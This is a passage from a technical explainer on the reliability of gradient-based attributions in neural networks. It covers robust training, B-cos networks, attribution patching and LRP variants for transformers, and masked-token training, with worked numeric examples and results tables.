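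Zhang and Zhu found a similar difference in real image classifiers. They repainted photographs in the style of artworks, which changes textures but mostly preserves shapes, and tested networks on repainted versions of photographs the networks had classified correctly. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the standard network recognised 7% of the repainted photographs, while the adversarially trained networks recognised 15% to 21%. When they stopped training a standard network early, so that its accuracy on ordinary photographs was as low as the adversarially trained networks', it also recognised only 7%. The adversarially trained networks therefore depended less on texture, and their lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference.

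Robust training is most useful to someone who is still choosing a network and can accept some loss of accuracy in return for smoother gradients. A bank that has to explain why it refused a loan last year can't retrain the classifier and explain the new one's decision instead, and neither can an outside auditor. Srinivas and Fleuret found that maps from smoother networks could identify pixels a standard network didn't need. This is encouraging, but a map from a different network may miss the unusual feature an auditor is looking for.

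Networks can also be trained directly to have recognisable gradients. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, did this to test whether robustness would follow. According to Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, it did on small datasets, but the benefits were small on a larger one. They got stronger gains on ImageNet by training gradients to concentrate on the edges in each image. So recognisable gradients and robustness seem to be connected in both directions. But once training rewards a map for following edges, edges in the map are no longer evidence that the network learned they were useful.

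*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses robust networks' internal features to measure the distance between images, and uses that distance to find realistic alterations that change a classifier's decision. This avoids the problem of explaining one network with another's gradients, because running the original classifier on the altered image shows whether its decision changes.

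### Networks with an exact linear summary

Another approach is to change the architecture so that the network's calculation for each input is exactly a weighted sum of the input features. *B-cos Networks* (2022) replaces the ordinary weighted sum w·x in each unit, where w has length 1, with

|cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · (w·x)

Here cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights, and B is a number greater than 1, such as 2. When x and w point the same way, the factor is 1 and the output reaches its maximum, the length of x. Otherwise the factor reduces the output. A unit responds strongly only if its weights resemble its input, so training tends to produce weights that look like relevant patterns.

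For any particular input, the factor is just a number, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives a single matrix W(x) with

output = W(x) · x

B-cos networks have no biases, so each feature's weight times its value is its contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the output. Ordinary ReLU networks have a similar linear form, but *B-cosification* (2024) notes that their biases leave part of the output unexplained. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the method to networks for graphs, adds that a ReLU network's weights generally don't resemble the input the way a B-cos network's do. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) applies the method to image generation.

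The summary is exact for the given input, but W(x) changes when the input changes. Take a single unit with B = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4). The input has length 5, so the cosine is 0.6, the output is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and W(x) is (0.6, 0). The true gradient also includes the effect of changing the angle, and is about (0.98, −0.29). Both methods give contributions that add up to 1.8, but they disagree about the second feature:

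| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution from W(x) | 1.8 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 2.95 | −1.15 |
| Actual fall in output when the feature is set to zero | 1.8 | −1.2 |

The B-cos summary exactly predicts the effect of deleting the first feature. It assigns the second feature no contribution, but deleting that feature raises the output from 1.8 to 3 because the input then points in the same direction as the weights. Gradient times input is nearly right about the effect of deleting the second feature and badly wrong about the first. An explanation can therefore describe exactly how the network computed one output and still wrongly predict the effect of deleting a feature, so B-cos explanations need the same tests on altered inputs as other explanations.

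Developers can use *B-cosification* to convert an existing network into one of this kind by changing its units and fine-tuning it. *B-cos LM* (2025), which applies the conversion to language models, notes as background that converted models in general need much less training than B-cos models trained from scratch and give equally faithful explanations. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the new summary explains the converted network, not the original.

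## Do the same limits hold for transformers and language models?

Gradients mispredict the effects of larger changes in language models too, and researchers have measured the size of the error in models with up to 32 billion parameters. There is less evidence on whether the other problems found in small image classifiers carry over.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, as are many image classifiers. A transformer turns its input into a list of vectors, one for each position, and updates them layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads copy information between positions, and a small ordinary network, the MLP, processes each position separately.

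### Gradients over words

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and first looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. Researchers take the gradient with respect to the embedding because a token can't change by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, with "good" at (2, 1) and "bad" at (−1, 1). The gradient of the logit for "positive review" at "good" is (0.3, −0.2). Gradient times input gives 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, which estimates how much the logit would fall if the embedding became (0, 0). Replacing "good" with "bad" changes the embedding by (−3, 0), so the estimated change in the logit is 0.3 × (−3) − 0.2 × 0 = −0.9.

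Only the second estimate describes a possible change to the text, because a vector of zeros usually isn't the embedding of any token. Integrated Gradients also evaluates the gradient at points between embeddings, such as (0.5, 1), and almost none of these correspond to any text. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) uses the embedding of a blank space, which is a real token, as the baseline, but almost none of the points along the path correspond to real tokens.

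With text, even the smallest edit is a jump, so a gradient is useful only if its linear estimate holds over long steps.

### Attention and normalisation

An attention head computes a score aⱼ for each position j, turns the scores into weights sⱼ with a softmax, and adds up information from all positions according to these weights. If gⱼ is the gradient of a logit with respect to the weight sⱼ, Edin and colleagues show that its gradient with respect to the score is

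sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ), summed over the other positions k

The gradient of the output with respect to an attention score is close to zero when the softmax saturates, giving one position nearly all the weight. It is also close to zero when several positions share the weight but carry the same information. Suppose three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and almost 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0. The gradient for each score is almost zero. Removing either of the first two positions shifts its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1, just as deleting one of two wolves from an image may leave the label unchanged. Removing both positions lowers the output to 0.

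Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They found it in every input they examined, with averages ranging from 65 to 1,200 times per input across models and datasets. The count depends on their thresholds for what counts as similar information and a large weight, but the effect is evidently common.

Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, causes another kind of compensation. In a simplified version, the network divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, and adds the results to get 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Setting the 3 to zero leaves (0, 4), which the network rescales to (0, 1), so the output falls by 0.4. Gradient times input predicts a fall of only 0.1. A common correction treats the length as a constant and predicts a fall of 0.6, which is closer but too high.

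A map of attention weights doesn't establish what the model relied on, even though it avoids gradients. Sarpong and Commey cite research in which quite different attention weights led to nearly the same predictions.

### Attribution patching

Researchers use activation patching to test which heads or neurons in a language model produce a certain answer. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use two prompts that ask which country a city is in, one about Barcelona and one about Beijing. To test a neuron, they run the model on the Barcelona prompt but overwrite the neuron's activation with its value from the Beijing prompt. The change in the log-probability of "Spain" is the neuron's effect. Each neuron at each token position needs its own run, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs 2.7 billion runs for a 1,024-token prompt.

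Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

1. Run the model on the Barcelona prompt and save every activation n.
2. Run it on the Beijing prompt and save every activation n′.
3. Backpropagate from the log-probability L of "Spain" in the first run to get the gradient for every activation.
4. Multiply each gradient by the change in the activation.

estimated effect = ∂L/∂n · (n′ − n)

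Attribution patching resembles gradient times input, but its features are activations inside the network and its baseline is the second prompt. Activation patching gives the true effect, so anyone can check the linear approximation directly. However, that effect is true only for this particular intervention, which mixes activations from two prompts in a way that perhaps no text would produce.

Suppose an attention head divides its weight between two positions. The weight on the first position is the sigmoid of a, the first position's score minus the second's, and the output is 10 times this weight.

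| Change in a | Estimate from the gradient | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 0.4 | +1.00 | +0.99 |
| From 6 to −1 | −0.17 | −7.29 |

The first estimate is almost exact. The second is 42 times too small because the weight starts at 0.998, where the sigmoid is nearly flat.

Kramár and colleagues found that saturated attention of this kind makes attribution patching miss important components. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, the weight falls by 0.729, and multiplying that change by 10 gives the correct −7.29. In a real model, the rest of the network is nonlinear too, so some error remains.

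Kramár and colleagues also found components whose effects cancel along different paths. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true value. They reduce this problem by blocking the gradient at one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which takes one backward pass per layer. Of the three neurons whose ranks improved most, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

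Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It located the most important components with less computation than the other approximations they tried, and the two fixes helped further. They recommend it only as a first screen, followed by activation patching of the top-ranked components. This second step exposes overestimates, but an important component with a very low estimate may never be checked.

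### How large the errors are

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the error for 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects.

They also tested a second-order correction, which adds ½·δᵀHδ to the estimate, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the Hessian. This takes about one more backward pass. Another version, which needs more compute, splits the change into five steps and corrects each one. In the name task below, the model is given a text in which Anna and Ben went to a shop and Ben gave a book to someone, and it has to continue with "Anna". In the factual task, it has to recall a fact.

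| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps | Integrated Gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Too expensive |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Too expensive |

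The corrections work very well in the first two rows and poorly in the others. Some of the remaining error is hard to explain by curvature, because it doesn't shrink when Integrated Gradients uses more steps. By the same theorem that guarantees completeness, adding up the gradient along the path from the old activation to the new one must give the exact effect if the steps are small enough. Yet for Pythia-410M the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.8% with about 40. The cause may be a mismatch between the measured and the estimated effect, or limited numerical precision. If so, the larger figures overstate how badly the linear approximation fails.

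Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to curvature in the network after the patched component. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the neuron's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network, and using it to correct the estimates made them far worse. They conclude that fixes for single nonlinearities are incomplete. Their evidence is convincing for activation functions, but they didn't test Kramár and colleagues' fix for saturated attention.

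A second-order correction that is large relative to the original estimate can also warn that the estimate is unreliable. In the saturated example, the correction is −0.60, about 3.5 times the estimate of −0.17. The corrected value, −0.77, is still far from the actual value of −7.29, so here the correction is more useful as a warning than as a fix. On Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those were that far off.

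These errors can affect conclusions about how a model works. One attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

Another remedy is to measure a few effects exactly and use the errors found there to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that within one prompt, many components' errors have the same sign. They exactly measured 256 neurons per layer, some chosen as a representative sample and the rest for their large estimates, and shifted all other estimates by the representative sample's median error. On a model with 32 billion parameters, this reduced the error by 14% to 18% compared with using the same time to measure only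 the neurons with the largest estimates. The remaining errors added up to about 1% of the total of all effects. This figure isn't comparable with the much higher one for attention heads, because here exact measurements had already replaced the largest estimates.

Zhang and colleagues also corrected each component's estimated average effect over many prompts, using its average error on earlier prompts. This reduced the error by 75% to 79% for factual completion. It raised the error by 52% for the name task on one model, probably because they had measured only the components with large estimates on each earlier prompt, and these weren't representative.

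### Changing the backward pass

One can also change how the signal passes back through a transformer's nonlinear parts, rather than correct the gradient afterwards. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and layer normalisation as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. Its method, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), treats the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants. This avoids their nonlinearity but ignores how a word can influence where the model attends.

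Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore extended LRP to pass scores back through attention. One of their rules divides the scores passed back through a product by the number of factors. Edin and colleagues give an example in which an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, so the attention score is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the score by 180, but gradient times input predicts 360 because it counts the full effect twice, once through the query and once through the key. Dividing by two, the number of factors, gives the correct 180. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier LRP methods for transformers lose part of the relevance because they ignore how the model represents word order.

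Edin and colleagues' own method, GIM, combines the division rule with a constant normalisation factor and a correction for self-repair. For the correction, it recomputes the softmax with flatter weights during the backward pass, so that positions with different information contribute and the gradient doesn't vanish. They compared methods by how much the prediction fell when they removed the highest-scoring tokens. The results for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, include:

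| Model | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.00 | 0.20 | Not available | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Both modified rules are clearly better than plain gradients on this test, and they differ little from each other. Most of GIM's advantage comes from its simpler parts. On Llama-3.2 1B, its score fell from 0.69 to 0.68 without the self-repair correction, but to 0.45 without the division rule and 0.36 without the constant normalisation factor.

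A comparison with activation patching also suggests that normalisation and activation functions cause much of the error in gradient-based estimates. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaced the gradient in attribution patching with LRP scores, without any special rule for attention. For the outputs of MLPs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between estimated and true effects rose from 0.006 to 0.956. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, it rose only from 0.47 to 0.62. The gains were smaller for attention heads, and in GPT-2 Small the correlation fell slightly, from 0.979 to 0.962. These figures all come from the name task, and estimates can correlate highly with the true effects but still be too large or too small.

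Like guided backpropagation, these rules no longer compute derivatives of the logit, so they need the same scrutiny. But Rezaei Jafari and colleagues keep the signs of the weights in linear layers. Sixt and colleagues criticized a common LRP variant whose maps hardly depended on the class, but their argument relied on the variant discarding negative weights, so it doesn't apply here.

A method that scores better on one test can score worse on another. Zhang and Wang found that GIM estimated the effects of single components significantly worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. On GPT-2's name task, GIM's error was 55%, compared with 18% for attribution patching. This is unsurprising because GIM is designed to estimate the effect of changing several interacting parts together. In the example with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, a score of zero for the first position is right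 if only that position changes, but wrong if the first two change together. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the right choice depends on the causal question.

### Vision transformers

There is less evidence on vision transformers. These models cut an image into patches and treat each patch like a token, but the pixels remain continuous, so the input can be changed by small amounts, unlike text. Attention and normalisation cause the same nonlinearity as in language models. Achtibat and colleagues report that their rules were more faithful than the alternatives on both vision transformers and language models.

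Gu and colleagues think gradients through the image-processing part of a multimodal model are an unreliable guide to what influences its answers, because the answers depend on both the image and the text. When two such models reported an object that wasn't there, applying a single mask found by the group's region search corrected 94% and 96% of the cases. This shows that searching with masks can find regions that matter to the answer, but it doesn't measure how wrong the gradients were.

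### Findings from small image models

Tests on large language models have found the same problems with the linear approximation and saturation. Different methods can also disagree about which inputs matter to a transformer. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) applied three methods to a small attention-based network that plans delivery routes. The gradient assigned about 60% of the importance to vehicle capacity and customer demand, while Integrated Gradients assigned the largest share, over 40%, to delivery times.

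Some of the limits follow from the mathematics, so they apply to transformers without new experiments. For example, a term shared by all the logits causes the same problem in any model that ends in a softmax. Most studies of attribution patching avoid this problem by using a log-probability or the difference between two logits.

The evidence for feature leakage, off-manifold gradients and an implicit density model comes from much smaller image networks. Robust training is a partial exception, because researchers have also tried a gradient penalty on a Swin Transformer. It is therefore an open question whether a language model's gradient highlights a word because other texts have a decisive word in that position. Researchers could test this with artificial texts modelled on BlockMNIST.

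### Training a model to handle missing words

Deleting a word from a prompt, like painting part of a photograph grey, can give a model an input unlike those it was trained on. To meet their condition that tests use only changes the model learned to handle, Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. During training, a special mask token replaces a random share of the words, from none to all, and the model has to restore them. The model learns to treat the mask as a position with no information, so the mask can serve as a baseline, and masking a word during a test produces an ordinary input. This removes the need for the retraining that Hooker and colleagues required for photographs.

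The model also routes its predictions through a layer of concepts that people can name. Madsen and colleagues trained it on about 1.35 trillion tokens, and its average benchmark score was within roughly 10% of the scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments, the penalty for adding the concept layer was small and didn't grow with scale. Their measures of interpretability improved with scale, but these concern the concepts, for example how accurately the model predicts them, not whether a gradient predicts the effect of masking a word.

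Training on masked text makes the test fairer but doesn't make the gradient more accurate. The step from a word's embedding to the mask's embedding is still large, and the output can curve along the way. A single score per word still can't describe both the separate and the joint effects of masking. Limiting the test to changes covered in training also leaves out others, such as deliberate misspellings, that may matter most to someone testing a model's security.

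Most existing language models were trained to predict the next word from complete text and have no token for a missing word. Anyone explaining these models' predictions has to choose a replacement, such as a blank space or a word from another prompt, and the scores depend on that choice.
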